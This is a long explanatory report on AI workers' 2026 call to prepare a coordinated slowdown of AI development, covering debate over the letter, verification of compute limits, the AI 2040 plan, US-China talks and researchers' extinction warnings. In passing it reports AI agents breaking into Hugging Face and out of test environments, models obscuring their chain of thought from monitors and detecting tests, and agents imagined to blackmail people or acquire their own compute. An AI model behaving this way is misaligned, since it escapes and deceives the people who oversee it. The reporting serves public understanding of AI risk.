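Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but he signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for carrying one out. He also doubted that the effort had to start globally, since he thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with and would sway many other countries. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a similar reason for signing. He said that companies have incentives to go as fast as they can and that changing the pace together would be hard and need preparation, so having the option was "obviously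 good".

Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further. He described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", the point at which AI's ability to build better AI feeds on itself like a nuclear chain reaction, and thought people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models, expected new models every couple of weeks that would make misuse and misalignment more harmful, and feared that safety work would fall behind. He thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", but could not build the necessary trust at short notice.

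Some signatories described what they had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who runs the early stage of training for Anthropic's models, reported that the models do more of that work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. He said he did not know where this would stop. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google said researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

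Several signatories had reservations about slowing AI at all. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary and could do more harm than good if governments designed it badly. Danny Sawyer of Google also feared that pacing would do harm, but preferred a method researched in advance to one improvised in a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam was not sure that automated research was the right thing to pace.

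Signatories' reasons ranged from fear for humanity's survival to wanting any future slowdown to be carried out competently. One signatory, the OpenAI employee known as Roon, wrote that he would press a magic button that day for a global slowdown in capabilities, The AI Daily Brief reported. The 1,324 signatures are evidence of support for preparing for a slowdown, but nobody knows how many signatories would have made the same choice as Roon.

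John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because he hoped the letter would establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, which it could do however the government replied. An engineer who privately wants to slow down may assume that engineers at rival companies do not. Once they have all signed the letter, each knows what the others think, and each knows that the others know it. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought that coordination would then become possible. Creating this common knowledge was probably the letter's most solid achievement, although it could work only among the companies whose staff had signed.

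### Did the letter understate the danger?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, went through the letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed and called it "decent by the standards of 2024", but thought it was far too soft. He particularly disliked the opening. He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement that it could make commuting dramatically better.

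Soares praised the passage about automated research and the admission that society might need more time. He complained that the letter was unclear about what the time was for, because "emerging risks" could mean either a break-in like the one that had just happened at Hugging Face or machines that displace humanity. He suspected that readers would assume the milder meaning while many signatories intended the second. He also thought that security measures and oversight would be useless against a superintelligence that could improve itself, and that mentioning them made the problem look manageable by ordinary methods. He would have written that the world may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

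Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence and shared some of Soares's disappointment with the opening. But he defended the letter as a whole, because he thought stronger wording such as "stop" would have driven away many signatories, whereas "pace" let people support preparations without committing to a halt. He agreed that the reference to risks was ambiguous but considered that an advantage, since people with different fears could sign the same text. He also thought that security and oversight were necessary, and that nobody had claimed they were sufficient.

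They also disagreed about the request's opening words, which refer to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares thought they were meant to pretend that the companies had things under control. Mowshowitz read them as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend an existing policy than to adopt a new one. Mowshowitz's reading is more plausible because the June executive order had just told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models.

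The signatories' comments support Mowshowitz on the word "stop". Hadfield, Song and Sawyer would hardly have signed a call to stop, and OpenAI might not have endorsed one. He is less convincing on why the letter doesn't mention extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which suggests that demands deter signatories more than frank descriptions of the danger do. The organisers could probably have mentioned extinction and kept most of their names, though this might have made an administration that disliked such talk less receptive.

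The policy researcher Tim Fist made the more practical criticism that the signatories had neither specified what the government should build nor offered lawmakers convincing evidence about the risks and the speed of progress. He suggested starting with more expertise inside government, more transparency from AI companies and better enforcement of controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz agreed with Fist's list but thought it would have been a serious mistake to put such details in the letter. He also wanted diplomatic work to begin at the same time, because it is slow.

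### The fear of a global gatekeeper

Other critics thought the letter went too far. Mowshowitz notes that many people cry "international tyranny" at any attempt to prepare for a deal between countries, whatever its contents. The fear has some basis, because a body that could slow AI everywhere would have to know what every large developer was doing and be able to stop them, and whoever controlled it could keep the best systems for themselves. The policy analyst Adam Thierer called the idea of a global AI gatekeeper very troubling and argued that it would not constrain China and would leave America more vulnerable.

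Mowshowitz mostly dismissed this objection, but he quoted a better answer from Daniel Faggella, who saw two obvious, terrible extremes. One was international tyranny, and the other was to "hurl uncontrollable AGI into the world in all directions". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-level ability across most tasks.) Faggella regarded the letter as an attempt to find a position near the middle.

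Some signatories shared the critics' fear. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands and leave people worse off. He signed because he thought a mechanism invented in a crisis was sure to be bad, and that early work could produce one that did not "let one actor own the future". Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced ones into private use, where few people could inspect them.

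Drago's argument is the best reply to Thierer, because governments that panic after a disaster are unlikely to design careful limits on their own power. It is incomplete, though, since tools built for an emergency would still exist afterward, and The AI Daily Brief observed that governments do not give back power they are given. The letter neither commits anyone to a world authority nor rules one out, and Ball's two-country agreement would not require one. Whether Thierer's objection is fair therefore depends on what governments eventually build.

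The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. The signatories had partly anticipated this by asking for an international effort, but the timing was poor, because the day before the letter came out, China's Commerce Ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" in a dispute over Chinese companies copying American models. Critics also suspected the big companies of using safety to keep competitors out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the signatories "could just stop".

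### The government's answer

The federal government does not appear to have answered the letter directly. Altman told reporters on July 29 that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, but that was his account of private talks. The letter asked the government to lead an international effort, whereas the Trump administration had argued that international rules on AI would hobble the United States against China. In September Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", though he was not replying to the letter. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

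Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, connected the letter to a proposed kill switch bill. Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about how much such letters can do. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found them very useful because officials know they lack expertise and can point to a public statement from experts to justify acting. Another thought that employees' letters work when they pressure the employees' own managers, and expected this one to fail as the physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons had.

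The clearest official response came from state legislators, who addressed the companies instead of Washington. In a letter of September 4 (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the labs to agree immediately among themselves on how to pace development. Schulman had wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. But competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, as two signatories of Pacing the Frontier, Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google, had already pointed out.

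## How a coordinated slowdown could be made to hold

The signatories of Pacing the Frontier wanted tools for slowing AI development everywhere at once, because they did not expect any company or country to slow down alone. A simple game makes their reasoning precise and shows roughly how good the tools would have to be.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

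| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing gains A one point either way, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. A promise to slow down does not help, since each side would gain a point by breaking it.

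A penalty can make slowing the better choice. Suppose an inspector catches a racer with probability p and imposes a fine of F points. The average fine for racing is then p × F, and slowing is better once that is greater than 1. The inspector has to catch more than 25% of violations if the fine is 4 points, and more than half if it is 2 points.

These results depend heavily on how much a country values racing alone. A country that expected superintelligence to make it permanently dominant might value that at 10 points instead of 4. It would then gain 7 points by racing against a slow rival, and a fine of 4 points would not deter it even if inspectors caught every violation. A country that expected to lose control of its own AI might value racing alone at only 2 points. It would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted its rival to do the same, so inspectors would only have to reassure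 it that the rival was complying.

The model leaves out a lot. There are more than two developers, some are well ahead of others, and nobody knows the real payoffs. Developers also choose repeatedly, so one might slow down now to keep a rival cooperating later. The most important omission is who imposes the fine. A government can fine a company, but no court can fine the United States or China. If one of them cheats, the main penalty is that the other resumes racing, which only hurts the cheater if it happens before the cheater has won. Inspectors would therefore have to catch violations quickly as well as often.

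### What a slowdown could limit

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, because inspectors can count chips but have no similar way to track ideas. However, a large cut in computing power may slow research by a much smaller factor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that published a detailed plan for a slowdown in July. He told a Lawfare podcast in August that a 90% cut in computing power would make AI research perhaps three times slower.

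A government could instead restrict training runs, which produce new models. The chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions (inference) need to exchange much less. Kokotajlo thinks slow connections between chips would make a data centre extremely inefficient for training. Such a data centre could still serve customers during a pause.

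How much AI has automated research is closest to what the signatories were worried about, but it is the hardest of the three to define, because counts of AI-written code don't measure how much of the thinking AI does. It would be easier to limit the computing power that research receives. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another interview with Kokotajlo, gives the example of requiring companies to spend 80% of their computing power on customers and 20% on research.

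The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, proposes starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power for inference for outside customers. Inference for internal use would have to be excluded because AI agents doing research inside a company also use inference. The rule would also have to cover the whole company. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, its researchers offset most of the effect by moving work to other models.

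### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that most existing chips are in giant data centres and that sales records would help to trace the others. He cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander helped write the group's plan, so he is not neutral, but the largest sites would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a supercomputer that needed about 300 megawatts in 2025. One ten times larger could hold over a million chips and would usually take years to build.

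Next, inspectors would have to find out what the chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the options and found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible. They argued that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often make up for this. But more access also creates more chances to steal secrets, so countries might be reluctant to accept it.

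Records of computing use would let inspectors check work they had not watched. The operator would log every job, and the logged jobs would have to account for everything the chips could have done over the period logged. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of jobs and compare the results with the log. Suppose that 1% of the logged jobs are false and that rerunning a false job always exposes it. Inspectors who reran 29 jobs would have a 25% chance of finding at least one false record, which is the threshold in the game with a fine of 4. Rerunning 300 jobs would raise that chance to 95%.

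Real records would be messier, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out six layers of verification, covers several complications. The same job can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors need a way to tell cheating from noise. Operators may run the same operation more than once, which makes it harder to account for all the computing power. The chips may contain hidden backdoors.

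Whistleblowers could reveal things that no device would detect, such as a data centre that a government never declared. A big secret project would need many skilled people, any of whom might talk. But whistleblowers would need protection from their own government, and foreign inspectors could do little for an engineer who stayed in China.

The equipment would be cheap compared with the data centres. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that equipping each new data centre would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to its cost. It is less clear when the equipment would be ready. Alexander expects it to take one or two years, but Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or not on track. A simple rule, such as a temporary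 ban on all large training runs, could probably start sooner with human inspectors, but rules that allow only some kinds of training would have to wait for better tools.

### What inspectors could miss

Even if inspectors found 98.5% of the chips, a government could use the rest in secret. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculated a secret project with the missing 1.5% would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a median estimate that China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. The co-author still sees a risk of around 20% that a secret project would overtake the countries in the deal or come close enough to force them to act.

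Open-weight models would make a secret project much more dangerous. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the AI Futures Project's default forecast, in which AI takes only two months to go from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be about ten times slower, so it would take about 20 months, still far less than a decade. A secret project could start from AI that already outperforms top experts by downloading a sufficiently capable model, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The group therefore advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, the numerical parameters needed to run them.

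Any limit on computing power would eventually lose its effect, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips. Alexander warns that a model that needs a city-sized data centre today may one day need only the hardware a university has. Inspectors could not watch every university, so a deal based on counting chips can last for years or decades but not forever.

### AI 2040: Plan A

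The most detailed proposal for a slowdown came out in early July 2026, a few weeks before the employees' letter. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The six authors assume that the US government follows their advice, while other countries act in their own interests.

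The main steps are these:

1. The United States and China declare their computing power and take joint control of the supply of new chips.
2. They pause all training of new models while they negotiate. Data centres continue to serve customers.
3. Training resumes at sites that inspectors from both countries can visit. Developers publish their algorithms and training methods but keep the weights secret.
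4. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and by the same amount.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to research how to make more capable ones safe.
6. Around 2040, if this research has succeeded, they allow superintelligence. If it hasn't, the pause continues.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and check on other countries, so the plan does not need the global gatekeeper that Adam Thierer feared. Change would still feel fast, because in the scenario the economy grows so quickly that governments cap growth at one doubling per year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs.

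Publishing the algorithms has a serious drawback, because secret projects could read them too. The co-author estimates that these projects could use about 38% of all progress, compared with 7% if developers kept their methods strictly secret. But outsiders would see about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, instead of none. Kokotajlo argues that one regulator might lack expertise or fall under the companies' influence, whereas thousands of outside researchers could spot a dangerous method.

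The plan also addresses what would happen if the agreement collapsed, by which time the world would have far more chips than when the agreement began. Kokotajlo estimates that a hundred times more computing power would make a renewed race ten times faster. The United States would therefore build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would expect the other to seize its data centres and would destroy the chips in them first. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" and also suggests kill switches that the rival country could operate.

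The authors considered stopping AI development altogether, which they call Plan S, but they doubt that a halt would last. Alexander compares a halt with nuclear arms control. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before New START expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. The authors would rather use the time before their own agreement collapses to make progress on safety.

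Their published estimates show how uncertain they are:

| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Will governments adopt Plan A or something like it? | 5–20% according to 80,000 Hours; 3–15% according to Friedman |
| Would there still be a total catastrophe under Plan A? | About 15% (Kokotajlo) |
| Would the deal break down or seriously weaken within ten years? | About 50% |
| Chance of a great future after ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% (co-author) |
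| The same after ten years of crude limits on computing power | 50% (co-author) |
| The same with no slowdown | 20% (co-author) |

The co-author gives crude limits a much lower score because time alone does not make AI safer. A well-run slowdown would let developers accept what the co-author calls a safety tax, for instance by using a less efficient kind of model whose reasoning people can read. A company that did this during a race would fall behind.

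The 95% is misleading on its own because it applies only if the deal is carried out well for ten years. If half of all deals collapse, and a collapse is as bad as never having slowed down, the chance of a great future is about 58% (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%). This is still almost three times the 20% chance without a slowdown, but all these numbers are guesses by people who favour the plan.

By August 3 Kokotajlo had raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his probability for Plan D, in which everyone races as fast as possible, from 30% to 20%. Lawfare's host, Kevin Frazier, linked the change to the Hugging Face break-in. Kokotajlo himself called the employees' letter and the two companies' endorsements very encouraging, because the employees and companies were in effect saying, "How about not plan D?" Since Plan A gained only three percentage points while Plan D lost ten, his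 confidence that someone would slow down seems to have grown more than his confidence that the two countries would agree on how.

Friedman, who criticizes that agreement, accepts that both countries might fear uncontrolled AI, but thinks this would not settle which of them keeps the lead. Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would be least willing to give. If the deal preserved America's lead, China would see it as containment. *Plan A by AI 2040*, another critique, raises the same problem about the later limits on robots and computing power. Limits per person would reduce China's lead over the United States in robots, while Americans would object to limits based on what each country already had.

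Friedman also worries about the data centres in Canada and Mongolia. A government that feared losing valuable chips might strike first or destroy them because of a false alarm. He would start with narrower measures, such as crisis hotlines, reciprocal notifications and limited access to civilian data centres.

His criticism of the bargaining is convincing. The authors have worked out in detail how inspectors could check a deal, but say much less about why both governments would sign it. Kokotajlo has since conceded part of the point. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

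### Antitrust law, China and the stock market

American companies could not agree on a slower pace by themselves without legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a pact between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. Safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that said its ban on competitive bidding among members prevented dangerous construction.

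The government could remove most of this antitrust risk. A company that slows down because the law requires it has not conspired with anyone, and one proposal in Congress would let a federal regulator limit the growth of AI capabilities. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should set the pace of AI, rather than any single lab or company. Antitrust law is a good reason to prefer public rules to a private pact, but not to reject a slowdown.

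The fear of losing to China is a more serious obstacle. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. On this view, a year of American caution might lose the country an advantage it could not regain.

One reply is that America can slow down a little without losing its lead. Kokotajlo puts the lead at about six months, so American companies could spend a few of those months on safety. He also argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing down in America would slow China too. This is plausible while China is behind, but it would become less true as Chinese companies caught up and had to make advances of their own. A pause of several years would therefore almost certainly require a deal with China, though a short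 one would not.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further and questions whether this is a race at all, since a country that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right and that his own group might be reinforcing a harmful story about competition with China. If Ngo is right, racing alone is worth much less than 4 in the game. If both governments believed him, they would need to trust each other but would not need large penalties. But each would have to believe that racing risks losing control of its own AI, and neither could be sure what the other believed.

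A slowdown could also hurt investors. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI and that a record third of US wealth depended on those shares. If they lost half their value, the whole market would fall by about 20%. Politicians would find it hard to accept such a loss to avoid a disaster that might never have happened.

Kokotajlo replies that AI would transform the economy even if its capabilities stopped improving, because businesses have barely begun to use what already exists. Some forms of slowdown would even help AI companies' revenue at first. For example, a law that made them move computing power from research to customers would give them more to sell. But share prices also reflect hopes for much better models, so a slowdown could still cause a crash. A government could limit the damage by announcing the rules well in advance.

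### US and Chinese talks

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to new talks on AI safety at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Even someone who wants to beat China could accept this argument.

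The American goals were modest. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) mentioned cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to continue talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. They later agreed to set up a communication channel and hold the next round in November, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

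A notification system would rely on each country to report its own incidents, so it would not slow anything down, but it could still be useful. If a Chinese model broke into American systems the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick call might keep Washington from treating it as a deliberate attack. The system would also give officials some practice at sharing bad news. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the government to go further and use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

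Trump's public position made a coordinated slowdown harder. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted the talks with Trump's open rejection of such guardrails that same week, when Xi was visiting the United States. A president can privately negotiate guardrails he dismisses in public, but he would have to defend a real limit on American companies to Congress and voters.

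### The appeal to the United Nations

On September 23 the heads of three AI companies testified at a UN Security Council meeting that France convened: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and, by video link, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. They did not sign a joint letter. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quoted Amodei as saying that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI."

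Both men asked governments to set safeguards and to keep any one company or country from gaining too much power over AI. Amodei was more specific, asking countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to establish common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse. A treaty that capped capabilities would need to verify both what models can do and how much computing power countries use.

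Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies' leaders were right and promised to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected the appeal, saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, so his rejection ruled out binding action there for now. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

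In September 2025 more than 200 world leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts signed an open letter calling for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). As of early December 2026, governments were very unlikely to meet that deadline, with less than a month left and the United States opposed to new global rules.

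## The September warnings from AI company staff and leaders

Two weeks before Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council, people inside their companies gave blunter warnings. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab could responsibly keep going at full speed for much longer. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Two of his former colleagues then publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. The four researchers predicted different things over different periods, and only some of them asked governments to do anything, though news reports tended to treat their statements as one warning.

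### Pachocki's essay

Pachocki (2026) gave the most technical warning, in *An Alien Mind*. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expected that progress could continue at its current speed until it reached recursive self-improvement. He thought AI systems would probably do more and more of their own development over the next few years. He did not give a probability or date for extinction.

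Much of the essay is about alignment, the problem of getting AI to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, in which an AI system tries to accomplish what people ask, from value alignment, in which it holds to broad principles even when its instructions conflict or it believes nobody is supervising it.

He thinks developers' two main ways of teaching values are both fragile. The first is to reward good behaviour during training, but the model may not apply the lesson to situations not covered in training. During the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values they had learned. The second is to give the model a decent character through the text it first learns from. Enough later training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model learns to adapt its good-sounding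 reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

OpenAI therefore relies heavily on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that models have no incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable because models were getting better at manipulating their reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. Their reasoning was also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. This is probably the most worrying part of the essay, because investigators knew that some agents in the break-in had considered it unauthorised from what the agents had written, and future models may not write such thoughts down.

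Pachocki also expected some agents to pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. His colleague Dean Ball similarly imagined "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, in a personal essay described by Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He did not accept this as an excuse for recklessness. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He also wanted the companies' own safety policies to become widely mandated conditions for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

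OpenAI showed no obvious sign of slowing down. It had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This makes his case for binding rules more persuasive than his hope for voluntary slowdowns.

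### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. On the evening of September 8 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still had equity in OpenAI.

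He criticised both companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. His statement that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" made headlines. He added that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

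Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that he considered the work inadequate given the pressure it was under. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he thought that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also said that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If he is right, a model's good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

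Coxon asked very little of governments. He named no bill, and his main appeal was to other researchers, whom he urged to "call for different conditions". But the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In another post, he objected to a private company launching the endgame of AI development from its office chat program, Slack. Forlini (2026) was therefore a little unfair to complain, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, that he suggested no legislation and gave no examples of leaders ignoring a warning.

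Forlini is right that the posts gave regulators nothing specific to investigate. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secrets. He resigned in protest. Some headlines used the word "whistleblower", which suggests evidence of wrongdoing that he did not offer.

### Hubinger and Marks

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

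Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He said developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals, Common Dreams reported.

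Marks also wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". As evidence, he cited models from several developers, including Anthropic, that had hacked their way out of tests and into real companies. Huamani (2026) recalled in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic had announced in the summer that its models had broken out of a test environment and into real computer systems. That announcement and OpenAI's disclosure came about a week apart.

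These two posts are better evidence than Coxon's because Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, and both worked on the problem they described as unsolved. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence deserves more weight than his 10% estimate. He would probably know if his company had a plan, but nobody is in a good position to know the probability of extinction. The Next Web pointed out that the figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower.

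### Why this warning spread

By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's May 2024 resignation from OpenAI over safety had drawn 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 resignation from Anthropic about 1 million, by paddo's count. People more senior than Coxon had given the same warning at least four times since 2023, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

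Forlini thought the break-in at Hugging Face had made the danger tangible, at a time when many people were already worried about data centres and jobs. paddo attributed the reach of what Coxon had written to colleagues who publicly confirmed it. Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who privately hold a view start to admit it once they see others doing so. John Schulman had hoped the July letter would create similar common knowledge, but this time the people involved were talking openly about extinction.

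Both explanations are plausible, and they are hard to separate because Leike's resignation came long before the break-in and drew no such public agreement from senior staff at his former employer. But paddo overstates colleagues' support for Coxon by counting Pachocki among the supporters. It quotes him as saying that the time "calls for extreme caution", but those words come from the essay he had published two days earlier.

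Coxon gave a series of interviews, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Within three days, lawmakers from both parties were calling for new rules, as BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported.

### Extinction, 2030 and what the field believes

Much of the coverage conflated three claims: that AI could cause extinction, that it could do so by 2030, and that most people in the field believe this. The four researchers' own claims were more precise and not all the same.

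| | What could happen | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | AI increasingly drives its own development, and people might not stay in control | The next few years | None given |
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Possibly in the next few years | None given |

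Only Hubinger gave a probability, and it covered the ten years to 2036. But Axios opened its report by saying all three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", and paddo's summary applied Hubinger's 10% to the same period. If a 10% risk over ten years were the same every year, it would be about 1% a year, or roughly 4% by the end of 2030. The 4% is not Hubinger's own estimate, since he may expect most of the danger to come early or late.

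The word "could" also covers a wide range of views. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction by 2030 is one in a thousand can sincerely say that AI could kill everyone by then, and so can someone who thinks it is likely. Extinction is therefore easy to defend as a possibility, but 2030 is much harder to defend as a realistic date, because all four premises of the argument for extinction risk would have to come true, and AI would have to gain the means to kill everyone, within about four years.

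Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, objected that people in AI safety use "existential risk" to mean very different things. He thought it useless to estimate the odds of annihilation, but credited Hubinger with at least making clear that he meant the death of all humans.

### What surveys of researchers found

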